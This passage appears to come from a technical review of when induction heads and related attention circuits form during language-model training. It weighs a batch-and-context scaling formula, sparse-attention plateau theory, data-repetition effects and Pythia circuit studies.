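Neither prediction is a real forecast, because the fit included the same models. Another set of constants from the same study allows something closer to a forecast. The researchers repeated six configurations with new seeds and refitted the formula to those runs alone, none of which were Pythia models. The average exponents changed to 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size, and α rose to 13.54. With these constants, the prediction for Pythia is about 330 steps, or 0.69 billion tokens, which is even earlier and further from what Li observed.

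### How good is the fit?

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates how well the formula works. Both counts are a number of steps multiplied by B × C, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the runs, so the counts would correlate even if the predicted steps were poor.

The six repeated configurations show how strong this effect is. The observed step at which induction heads form ranges from about 810 to 20,300, so a rule that predicts the same step for every run is badly wrong. Yet on a logarithmic scale, the token counts this rule predicts have a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones.

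Aoyama and colleagues ran a fairer test by predicting steps for runs left out of the fit. They divided the 35 models into five groups of seven, fitted the formula to four groups and predicted the fifth. The R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. Adding model size to the formula made almost no difference. These are good results for a formula with three constants, but they mostly test interpolation, because each held-out run has close neighbours in the other groups.

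The six repeated configurations show where the errors are. This table compares the published formula's predictions with the observed steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted step | Observed step | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 1.58 |
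| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 1.05 |

Differences between random seeds cannot explain the formula's larger errors, which reach 58 per cent, because timing typically varied by only 2 to 16 per cent between seeds. The seeds may agree less closely than these figures suggest, since all the runs had checkpoints at the same token counts. With a batch size of 128, for instance, the average estimated formation point is 127 million tokens, but the nearest checkpoints are at 100 million and 200 million, so the estimate relies on fitted lines to fill the gap.

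The evidence covers a narrower range than Aoyama and colleagues claim. They write that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per step, but their models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, or just over two orders of magnitude. Tokens per step vary by a factor of 4,000, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude.

### Large batches and long contexts

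As batches grow, the formula's predicted number of steps falls towards zero. This cannot be right, because a model needs some minimum number of updates to build a circuit.

The observed number of steps already seems to be levelling off. Between batch sizes of 128 and 512, the formula predicts a 40 per cent drop, but the observed drop was 16 per cent. Between context sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, it predicts a 35 per cent drop, but the observed drop was 11 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed that the formation step hardly changed once the batch size passed 128, and they connect this with the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but beyond some size the estimate is already good enough that more tokens per step add little.

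The same idea may explain why earlier formation does not always mean a better model. With the context size fixed at 1,024, the final loss improved as the batch size rose from 4 to 64, then worsened as it rose further to 512, even though induction heads formed at earlier and earlier steps. All the runs used 1 billion tokens, so a larger batch meant fewer updates. Developers who chose a batch size to make induction heads form earlier could end up with a higher loss.

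Very long contexts might even delay formation. They contain more repeated pairs to learn from, but the head must also find the right token among more candidates. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of later formation in some of their long-context runs, but they are not sure that the harder search is the cause or that the delay would appear in other settings. If the delay is real, they write, the formula may mainly describe the range before longer contexts start to delay formation.

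The models from 2022 test the formula outside its fitted range. Olsson and colleagues used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about 1 million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of about 128. With these settings, the formula predicts formation at about step 360, or 0.37 billion tokens. In the small models, the phase change began at about 1 billion tokens, nearly three times as late. Measured from the start of the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the error is a factor of almost seven. Some of that error could come from dating, because Olsson and colleagues chose the phase-change window shown in their plots from the change in in-context learning, not from a fitted knot. The formula's prediction was also too early for Pythia, but by less.

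### Settings the formula leaves out

Developers make many choices before a run besides batch size and context size. All the GPT-2 models in the fit used a peak learning rate of 0.0005, so the formula cannot be used to predict how a different rate would change when induction heads form. The learning rate rose from near zero during a warm-up that lasted 1 per cent of the run, or 10 million of the 1 billion training tokens. The warm-up ended before induction heads formed in any of the six repeated configurations.

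In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning-rate warm-up lasted the first 1.5 billion tokens. The predicted point of 0.37 billion tokens is about a quarter of the way through the warm-up, when the learning rate was still well below its peak. The low learning rate may plausibly explain the delay, though nobody has tested this by retraining those models with a shorter warm-up. Olsson and colleagues argue that no scheduled change in the learning rate explains the phase change itself, but the warm-up ends within their window of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

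Current practice makes this harder to standardize. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) uses 1,000 or 2,000 warm-up steps with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, but none with Muon, a newer one. For runs with large batches, the formula predicts that induction heads form within the first few hundred steps. With AdamW those steps would be in the warm-up, while with Muon the learning rate would already be at its peak. According to *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), the best warm-up length also depends on the length of the run and the peak learning rate, for both optimizers. A developer who tunes a small test run and a large final run separately may therefore give them different warm-ups, and so different formation points, even with the same batch and context sizes.

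The decay in the learning rate after the warm-up may have affected the fitted exponents. Every GPT-2 run lasted 1 billion tokens, and the learning rate fell gradually over the run once the warm-up ended. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, a run takes about 61,000 steps, and induction heads formed 5 per cent of the way through. With a batch size of 512, a run takes only about 1,900 steps, and they formed 43 per cent of the way through, when the learning rate had already dropped considerably. Some of the apparent effect of batch size could therefore be an effect of the schedule. Training with the same batch size for different lengths of time would test this by showing whether induction heads form after a different number of steps.

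Architecture also affects when induction heads form. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, while Pythia rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on position. Li compared similar schemes in two-layer models trained on an artificial task that required induction, with five seeds for each scheme. The induction circuit formed after 600 steps with learned position vectors and after an average of 940 with rotation. If real language models behave the same way, a single formula for both families will predict that induction heads form earlier in Pythia than they do. The error above is in that direction, but Li's models are far too small to show how large the effect would be in Pythia.

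The training text and the tokenizer also differed between the two families, and both affect how often pairs of tokens repeat. Aoyama and colleagues did not have the compute to rerun their experiments with other tokenizers or text collections, so they measured the repetition in several combinations of the two instead. Those measurements show that the inputs differ, but not how much the differences would shift the point at which induction heads form.

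### Can the formula be used for frontier models?

Aoyama and colleagues think the same pattern may hold in larger models, since they saw no effect of size up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is a reasonable guess if only model size changes. The larger problem is that frontier developers train with far more tokens per step than any run used to fit the formula, and the formula seems to be inaccurate in that range.

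Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each batch. The formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 130 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. But the runs with large batches suggest that the number of steps may stop falling at around 800, which would put formation at about 13 billion tokens, six times later. No public measurements at this scale show which prediction is closer.

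The two estimates of when induction heads form, 0.02 and 0.13 per cent of the way through training, differ little relative to the whole run. Both fall before the original OLMo's first checkpoint, at step 1,000, so a developer who wanted to test the prediction would have to save checkpoints much earlier and more often.

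## Why do data and training settings change the time of formation?

Aoyama and colleagues fitted their batch-and-context formula to observed formation times, so it does not explain why an induction head takes hundreds or thousands of steps to form. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The emergence of sparse attention*. A head that has to pick one token out of many starts by spreading its attention over all of them, so the token it needs has almost no effect on the output and training has almost nothing to reinforce. This idea gives a formula for the delay in a very simple model, but in language models it mostly predicts which changes to the data should make induction heads form sooner.

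### Two things that wait for each other

Sparse attention means that a head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, as an induction head does. To study how it develops, Zucchet and colleagues invented a task with one relevant token. The model receives T random vectors, each a list of d numbers, and has to output W*x_T, where x_T is the last vector and W* is a fixed matrix. All the other vectors are noise. The model is a single simplified attention layer:

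y = W Σ softmax(a)_t x_t

The model has to learn the matrix W and the T attention scores in a. Unlike in a real transformer, these scores do not depend on what the tokens contain.

Two numbers are enough to follow the training. The first, w, measures how far W has moved towards W*. It starts at 0 and equals √d when the two matrices match. The second, Δ, is the gap between the last token's attention score and the score of any other token. It determines s, the last token's share of the attention:

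s = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ))

At the start Δ is 0 and s is 1/T, which is 0.2 per cent for a sequence of 512 tokens.

While w is 0, the model outputs zero wherever it attends, so changing its attention has no effect on the loss. W therefore changes first, but very slowly, because the relevant token barely affects the output while s is tiny, and the training signal for W is weak but nonzero. As w grows, attending to the right token starts to reduce the loss, and the extra attention strengthens the signal for W. Because each change speeds up the other, the loss hardly moves for a long time and then drops sharply.

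Zucchet and colleagues write this as two equations:

dw/dt = s(√d − sw)/d − (1 − s)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = s(1 − s) × [w(√d − sw)/d + (1 − s)w² / (d(T − 1))]

In each equation, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise. The equations assume that training steps are very small, so time t is continuous, and that each step is based on the average over all possible data. With plain gradient descent, the number of steps is roughly t divided by the learning rate.

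### How long is the wait?

Near the start, when T and d are large, the equations reduce to

dw/dt ≈ k(1 + Δ)

dΔ/dt ≈ kw

where k = 1/(√d × T). The solution is w = sinh(kt) and Δ = cosh(kt) − 1. At first w grows in proportion to t, while Δ grows in proportion to t², which is why attention lags behind. In this approximation, the loss has fallen by a fraction ε of its starting value at time

t = ½ × √d × T × arcsinh(ε × √d × T)

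For large x, arcsinh(x) is close to ln(2x), so the delay is of order √d × T × ln(√d × T). Because the sequence length T is outside the square root, doubling it slightly more than doubles the delay. Quadrupling the dimension d has the same effect.

Take 512 tokens of dimension 64, and count the plateau as over when the loss has fallen by 80 per cent. Then √d × T = 8 × 512 = 4,096, and

t = 2,048 × arcsinh(0.8 × 4,096) ≈ 2,048 × 8.79 ≈ 18,000

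With a learning rate of 1, that is about 18,000 steps. For 1,024 tokens, the same calculation gives about 38,800.

These figures are too high because the approximation is accurate only near the start. While s is small, it grows as e^Δ/T, which is much faster than the simplified equations allow. Restoring that growth gives dw/dt ≈ ke^Δ and dΔ/dt ≈ kwe^Δ. Dividing the second by the first shows that Δ = w²/2, and the length of the plateau becomes

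(1/k) ∫ e^(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) × √d × T ≈ 1.25 × √d × T

with w running from 0 to infinity. This gives about 5,100 for the example, and the logarithm has disappeared. Simulations support the shorter estimate. Zucchet and colleagues fitted their simulated plateaus with 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, which comes to about 5,600. The exponents are almost exactly the 1 and ½ of the theory.

### Why repetition helps

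Zucchet and colleagues studied two kinds of repetition. In the first, the relevant token appears R times in the same sequence. At the start of training, the copies together receive R times as much attention as a single copy would, and the plateau shortens to √d × T/R, up to a constant factor. In the example above, four copies would cut the plateau from about 5,600 to 1,400.

The second kind is repetition across training examples. With probability p, the relevant token is one particular vector that recurs throughout training. W learns to handle this vector early, attention to the relevant position then becomes useful sooner, and the model learns the rest of W faster as a result. The delay becomes proportional to

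√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, this shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.2 when p is 0.1 and by a factor of 4 when p is 0.5. The advantage is temporary, because the model is trained on fewer examples of everything else and so learns more slowly later on.

### What changes in a real transformer

To see how much of this carries over, Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task. The relevant token could be anywhere in the sequence, and an extra input marked it. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop, but the exponents were different:

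| Model and task | Exponent on sequence length | Exponent on dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, simulated | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| One-layer transformer, plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |

In the simplified model, doubling the length delays learning more than doubling the dimension does, but in the transformers the dimension has the larger effect. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam made learning up to almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task and lowered the exponent on length. When the relevant token was always in the same place, the exponent on length for the one-layer model with Adam fell to about 0.3.

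The size of the transformer had little effect on the length of the plateau. Doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4 per cent, and doubling the number of heads by about 12 per cent, although the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each size. This fits evidence that language models of different sizes form induction heads at similar points.

Repetition shortened the plateau both within a sequence and across examples, but only the effect within a sequence followed a power law. Increasing the number of copies in a sequence shortened the plateau by the same power as reducing the sequence's length. Repetition across examples had a stronger effect at high dimensions.

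In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) also point to attention as the bottleneck. In shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, they found that attention improves during the plateau, before the loss falls. Intervening directly on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

### Learning two attention patterns at once

An induction circuit needs two sparse patterns, one to find the previous token and one to find the match. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with an associative recall task. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, such as "Y I, A X, Z Y", and ends with a query, such as "Z". The model must answer with the token paired with the query, here "Y".

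They counted the training steps until a four-layer transformer reached 5 per cent accuracy, and found

steps = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary makes learning take 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it take 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because the model has to learn both attention patterns together, and each contributes to the exponent. Part of the increase could also come from the learning rate, which the researchers chose from three options for each setting. The larger tasks needed lower rates, which can increase the number of training steps.

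A mathematical result supports their explanation. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a two-layer model reduced to three trainable numbers, one for each part of the circuit. They proved that the time an induction head takes to form grows as the square of the number of pairs, N. The output part develops first, in time proportional to N. It learns to output an average over the context, which is slightly better than nothing because the average includes the right answer. The matching part develops next, in time proportional to N², because it relies on the untrained first layer, which passes on only a faint trace of each previous token. The part that attends to the previous token develops last, and it does so quickly because the other two are already in place.

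Researchers have seen a different order in language models. In Hoogland and colleagues' small model, previous-token heads developed before induction heads. This is probably because the previous token helps with many predictions in real text, such as the end of a common phrase, so previous-token heads can be useful before any induction head uses their output. In Muşat and colleagues' task, previous-token heads are useful only as input to induction heads.

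Repetition also sped up associative recall. Transformers learned the task up to four times sooner when their training sequences repeated the queried pair, and up to twice as soon when a few queries were more common across the training data. Both speedups were measured on test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, however, the models learned shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent value in the context. This can work well when the queried pair usually appears several times, but it fails when every pair appears once.

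### Repetition in real training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetitive text in real training data on four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how giving each training sample more weight would change a particular head's score. The most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. They then reran part of the training with changed data. Duplicating these samples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the data, made induction heads form sooner, while removing them delayed or suppressed formation. Duplicating or removing random samples had almost no effect.

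All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the data affected when the heads formed more than how high they finally scored. No small set of samples was essential, since induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples in the period when the heads were forming. Influential samples were also spread evenly through training, which suggests that formation depends on gradual accumulation rather than on particular documents.

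Chen and colleagues also generated artificial text containing the patterns they had found with the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the test period. In the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples. A small model can therefore help identify data that speeds up a larger one, at least over this range of model sizes. However, the experiment compared scores at a fixed time, so it does not show how many steps the extra data saved.

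Across the seven repetition rates that Aoyama and colleagues compared, more repetition tended to go with earlier formation, as the theory predicts. But the correlation of −0.64 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### How much repetition does an induction head need?

Some training data may never produce induction heads. To find the boundary between data that do and data that don't, Aoyama and colleagues defined two measures of repetition. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability, P_B, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

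In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again, and the second E by F again. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeats are therefore followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

The researchers generated artificial text using the word-pair statistics of English web pages, and controlled the frequency and reliability in the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models with two layers and 50 million parameters, one on each combination, and fitted their final prefix-matching scores with a formula. Its boundary is

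P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

Above this line, the predicted score is more than 0.5. The line falls at a reliability of 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and at 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5. Some induction heads formed slightly below the line, so a score of 0.5 is a strict threshold for success.

Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to induction heads. This makes sense because copying is a poor strategy when it is wrong nine times out of ten.

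The boundary does not hold for ordinary text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.30, and the fitted formula predicts a score of almost zero. Yet induction heads formed in models trained on this text with a context of 64 tokens. Measuring only the second half of each sequence would raise the figures slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

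The averages may be misleading because repetition in real text is uneven. A name or technical phrase may recur almost word for word, while "the" is followed by something different nearly every time. The artificial text had the same target rates for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this imitates language reasonably well. The boundary is therefore good evidence that both kinds of repetition matter, but developers cannot use it to check whether a real dataset will produce induction heads.

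In a further experiment, the researchers generated text from scratch to see which other properties of language matter. They varied three:

- Local dependency means that each token affects which token comes next.
- Categories are groups of tokens that tend to be followed by similar tokens, much like nouns or verbs.
- A Zipfian distribution has a few very common words and many rare ones, with a word's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

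No combination of text properties produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. When both were 0.9, induction heads formed in every text with local dependency. Categories and word frequencies made a difference only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the text that had all three properties.

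Models trained on data without local dependency had low prefix-matching scores even when repetition was very high. But some of them scored well on the other measures of induction, so local dependency may be necessary only for the usual form of the mechanism.

### Do longer contexts delay formation?

With a longer context, the mechanism forms later in the associative recall experiments and in Muşat and colleagues' proof, but usually after fewer steps in Aoyama and colleagues' language models.

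Part of the disagreement comes from the training clock. Measured in tokens, longer contexts delay formation in language models too.

They suggest that the rest comes from differences between the tasks. The recall tasks have only one question per sequence, so a longer sequence adds distractors but nothing more to predict. In language modelling, a longer sequence also adds more repeated pairs and more tokens to learn from at each step.

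The formula predicts formation after 29 per cent fewer steps when the context is quadrupled and the batch size is quartered. This change keeps the tokens per step the same, so extra tokens per step cannot be the whole explanation. Repetition could account for this reduction. In the web text, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14, so the share of tokens where copying works rises about fivefold. In the theory, the delay depends on T/R, so a longer sequence does not add to the delay if the number of useful copies grows equally fast.

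Aoyama and colleagues call their explanation only plausible, and their finding that repetition had no clear effect on the starting point counts against part of it. A direct test would vary the context length while holding the tokens per step and the measured repetition constant. If the retrieval problem is real, longer contexts should then delay formation in language models, even when time is measured in steps.

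### Starting with the circuit in place

Every result so far comes from models that started with random or zero weights. In the theory, a better starting point shortens the plateau. If the relevant token starts with four times an equal share of attention, the plateau is a quarter as long.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested how starting weights affect a language model with 127 million parameters. They trained the model first on a small "pre-pretraining" text and then on English. Between the two stages, they replaced the tokenizer and reset the parts of the model tied to particular tokens, so that the model could not reuse its vocabulary.

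A model that started the second stage from random weights formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words of training. For these settings, the batch-and-context formula predicts formation at about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. The prediction is within the observed range, though probably late for the start of the rise. This model is a better test of the formula than most because it was not part of the fit.

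Models that had already trained on English formed induction heads much sooner in the second stage, and in nearly the same positions as before. After 10 million words, their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was up to 45 per cent lower than that of the model that started from random weights. Pre-pretraining on German or Turkish also helped substantially. Models pre-pretrained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets, formed no induction circuit in the first stage and did not form one any sooner in the second.

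Fittschen and colleagues tested whether the circuit caused the improvement by copying its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with random weights. After 30 million words, this model had 79 per cent of the full benefit, compared with 37 per cent when they copied the first layer and six random heads. They also built a circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights. Its induction heads scored 0.74 to 0.81 before any training, and the model gained 102 per cent of the benefit. The head start therefore came from the circuit's function, not from knowledge of English.

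The benefit faded once the model with random weights had formed its own circuit. By 300 million words, the best English-trained models were only about 1 per cent ahead. The experiment covers one model size and three random seeds, but it implies that a formula fitted to models with random starting weights will wrongly predict when the circuit forms in a model that inherits weights from earlier training.

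### When the theory gives a date

The theory gives a specific formation time only for the simplified model, where the sequence length, dimension, number of copies and learning rate are all known. For a transformer trained on an artificial task, researchers have to fit the exponents again. They can then use the new fit to predict the formation time for a longer or shorter version of the same task, but probably not for a different optimizer.

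Nobody knows what values of T, d and R to use for a language model, because a page of text contains many possible patterns, each with its own relevant tokens. The theory therefore predicts only whether a change makes formation earlier or later, not by how much. More reliable repetition and a partly formed circuit should both lead to earlier formation, and the experiments by Chen and Fittschen and their colleagues support this. Whether a longer context makes formation earlier or later depends on the training clock and on how quickly repetition increases.

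Even if we correctly predict whether a change in data makes a mechanism form earlier or later, the forecast can be poor if other settings matter more. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is much more repetitive than the web text used to derive most of the batch-and-context formula. In 1,024-token sequences, the Pile's reliability is about 0.54, compared with 0.14 for the web text. Induction heads should therefore form earlier in Pythia than the formula predicts, but the available measurements suggest they form later. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues placed formation at steps 1,400 to 1,500, or about 3 billion tokens, while the formula predicts that the rise begins at 0.8 billion. Differences in learning rate, warm-up and architecture could outweigh the effect of repetition. Training otherwise identical models on the two texts would show how large that effect is and whether the formula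 needs a term for it.

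## Do other attention heads and circuits form at predictable points?

Some of them do. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, several kinds of attention head develop within the first 8 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. But the two largest Pythia models learned one task more slowly than mid-sized ones, and some structures develop at very different times even in models of the same size. Researchers also can't predict which heads will end up doing a given job, because the job often moves from one head to another during training.

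### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison across sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through training, using four short tasks that other researchers had already studied in finished models. The best known is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

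To find the circuit for a task, Tigges and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. They also write a corrupted input that calls for the opposite answer. In this example, they change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" should come next. An edge matters if patching in its activation from the corrupted input changes the answer.

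Testing edges one at a time would be too slow for so many checkpoints. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · g_v

where z_u is the output of component u on the normal input, z′_u is its output on the corrupted input, and g_v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. A gradient at a single point can misjudge a large change, so Tigges and colleagues used a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

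They then kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and searched for the smallest faithful set. They counted a circuit as faithful if the model kept at least 80 per cent of its performance on the task when every edge outside the circuit carried corrupted activations. For example, if the whole model gives "Mary" a 3-logit lead, the circuit alone has to give it a lead of at least 2.4. The search covered circuits with up to 5 per cent of the model's edges, so if a circuit passes, a small part of the model is enough for most of its performance on the task. The circuit may still be missing some relevant components, and Tigges and colleagues know of no definitive test for that.

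The 80 per cent criterion is relative to what the model can do at the same checkpoint. Before a model has learned the task, it has almost no performance to account for, so a circuit found at that stage means little. Tigges and colleagues therefore dated when the model learned the task and when particular heads in the circuit developed their behaviour.

### Four tasks in eight model sizes

The other three tasks were:

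- **Gendered pronouns.** After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Greater-than.** After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should continue with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement.** After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

Tigges and colleagues tested these abilities in all eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest model eventually performed about equally well. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the task, larger models also learned no faster. Models above 70 million parameters all learned gendered pronouns at roughly the same rate, and those above 160 million all learned the greater-than task at roughly the same rate. Published Pythia scores on four question-answering benchmarks showed a similar limit.

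Indirect object identification was the exception. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models had learning curves more like that of the 160-million model. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would probably have wrongly expected the two largest to learn the task as fast as the mid-sized ones.

The cause of the delay is unknown. To save compute, Tigges and colleagues did not look for circuits in the two largest models, so we can't tell which part of the circuit formed late. Those models' lower learning rates could be responsible, but they would have to delay this task without delaying the greater-than or pronoun tasks.

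*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a 2026 paper, reports that emergence times differ between examples of the same task, which makes trends across model sizes harder to measure. Tigges and colleagues averaged their results over 70 examples of indirect object identification, so a minority of slowly learned examples could make the average improve slowly.

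### When the heads form

Induction heads contribute to both greater-than and indirect object identification. Tigges and colleagues also looked for three other kinds of head in these circuits:

- **A name-mover head** attends to the correct name and copies it to the output. Its score is the share of test names that would be among the head's top five outputs if it attended to them perfectly.
- **A successor head** recognizes an item in a sequence and raises the probability of the next one, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Its score is the share of numbers, days and months for which the head favours the right successor over every other item in the test.
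- **A copy-suppression head** attends to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat, and lowers its probability. In the example sentence, it works against "John".

Adding up each score over the heads in the circuit at each checkpoint shows when each type of head formed. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads appeared at around the same time, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterward. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned indirect object identification. Copy-suppression heads formed in the same period, but faster in some models than in others.

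The latest token count at which name-mover heads form is four times the earliest. But a forecast of 4 billion tokens for every model size would have been right to within a factor of two, and the whole range lies between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of the way through Pythia's training.

The method may overstate how closely heads and abilities are linked. It counts a head only if it belongs to the circuit at that checkpoint, and circuits mean little until the model can do the task. It might therefore have missed a name-mover head that developed well before the ability. Scoring every head in the model, not just those in the circuit, would show whether any developed that early.

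Tigges and colleagues suggest that attention heads and circuits form at similar points in training across the Pythia models because models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and every Pythia model trains on the same text. If so, training on different text should change when the heads and circuits form, but the Pythia models can't be used to test this.

### The same algorithm with different heads

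Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm for indirect object identification in the finished 160-million-parameter model. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier copy, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use that information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
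3. The name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower "John".

To find out whether other checkpoints and sizes used the same algorithm, the researchers measured how much of each step came from the expected heads. Suppose that disabling everything that feeds the name-mover heads lowers the logit difference by 2, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads' input to them lowers it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads then account for 60 per cent of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads' shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. These shares stayed steady once the circuit had formed.

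The heads filling these roles changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. Performance barely changed either time. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the heads used for subject-verb agreement also change. Two heads in the last layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model carry almost all the information early on, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier is the most important. None of the models in that study has the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

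The set of induction heads also changes during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares the first induction heads to form with those at the end of training in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Of the heads in either set, only 29% to 33% were in both. In one of the models, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely stopped attending to the correct token by the end of training.

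But a head can still be part of the circuit after its induction score falls. In Pythia, removing the heads that later faded lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but had no effect at the end of training. In another model, removing a faded head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end, from a baseline of only 4 to 5 per cent. That head had switched to finding the earlier copy of the current token, which also helps with induction. A researcher tracking only the usual induction score would have recorded both cases as the loss of an induction head.

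Retraining also changes which heads perform a task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds. All six learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text, but each used different heads. A forecaster can therefore reasonably predict that name-mover heads will form by 8 billion tokens, but not which heads in which layers will become name-movers.

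Circuits also tend to have more components in larger models, because more heads share each role. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six model sizes at most, only the greater-than correlation would pass a conventional significance test. Circuit size fluctuated considerably during training in some models, so it would be difficult to forecast even if the trend is real.

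### Retrieval heads: a late rise in one run

A retrieval head copies needed information from far back in the context. Researchers find these heads by hiding a random passphrase in a long document and asking the model for it. Unlike induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, retrieval heads attend to whatever answers the question, though one head could do both.

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) counts a head as a retrieval head if its most-attended token is part of the hidden sentence in more than 10 per cent of tests. In the released OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 87 of the 1,024 heads qualified. Switching them off cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

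Bayram then applied the same detector to 45 checkpoints from that model's training. The count stayed at about 100 until 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449, apart from one brief dip. The rise came about 250 times later in training than the latest date for name-mover heads in Pythia. No Pythia model could have shown a rise this late, because they all stopped training at 300 billion tokens.

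Retrieval heads had probably formed by the first checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, although Bayram describes them as forming late and abruptly. That checkpoint already had about 100 of them, more than the 87 that the finished model needed, so the change at 2 trillion tokens was probably an increase in their number. Even that increase is uncertain, because the released model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads by the same kind of test. The checkpoints come from the first stage of training, so a later stage may have reduced the number, but Bayram does not explain the difference.

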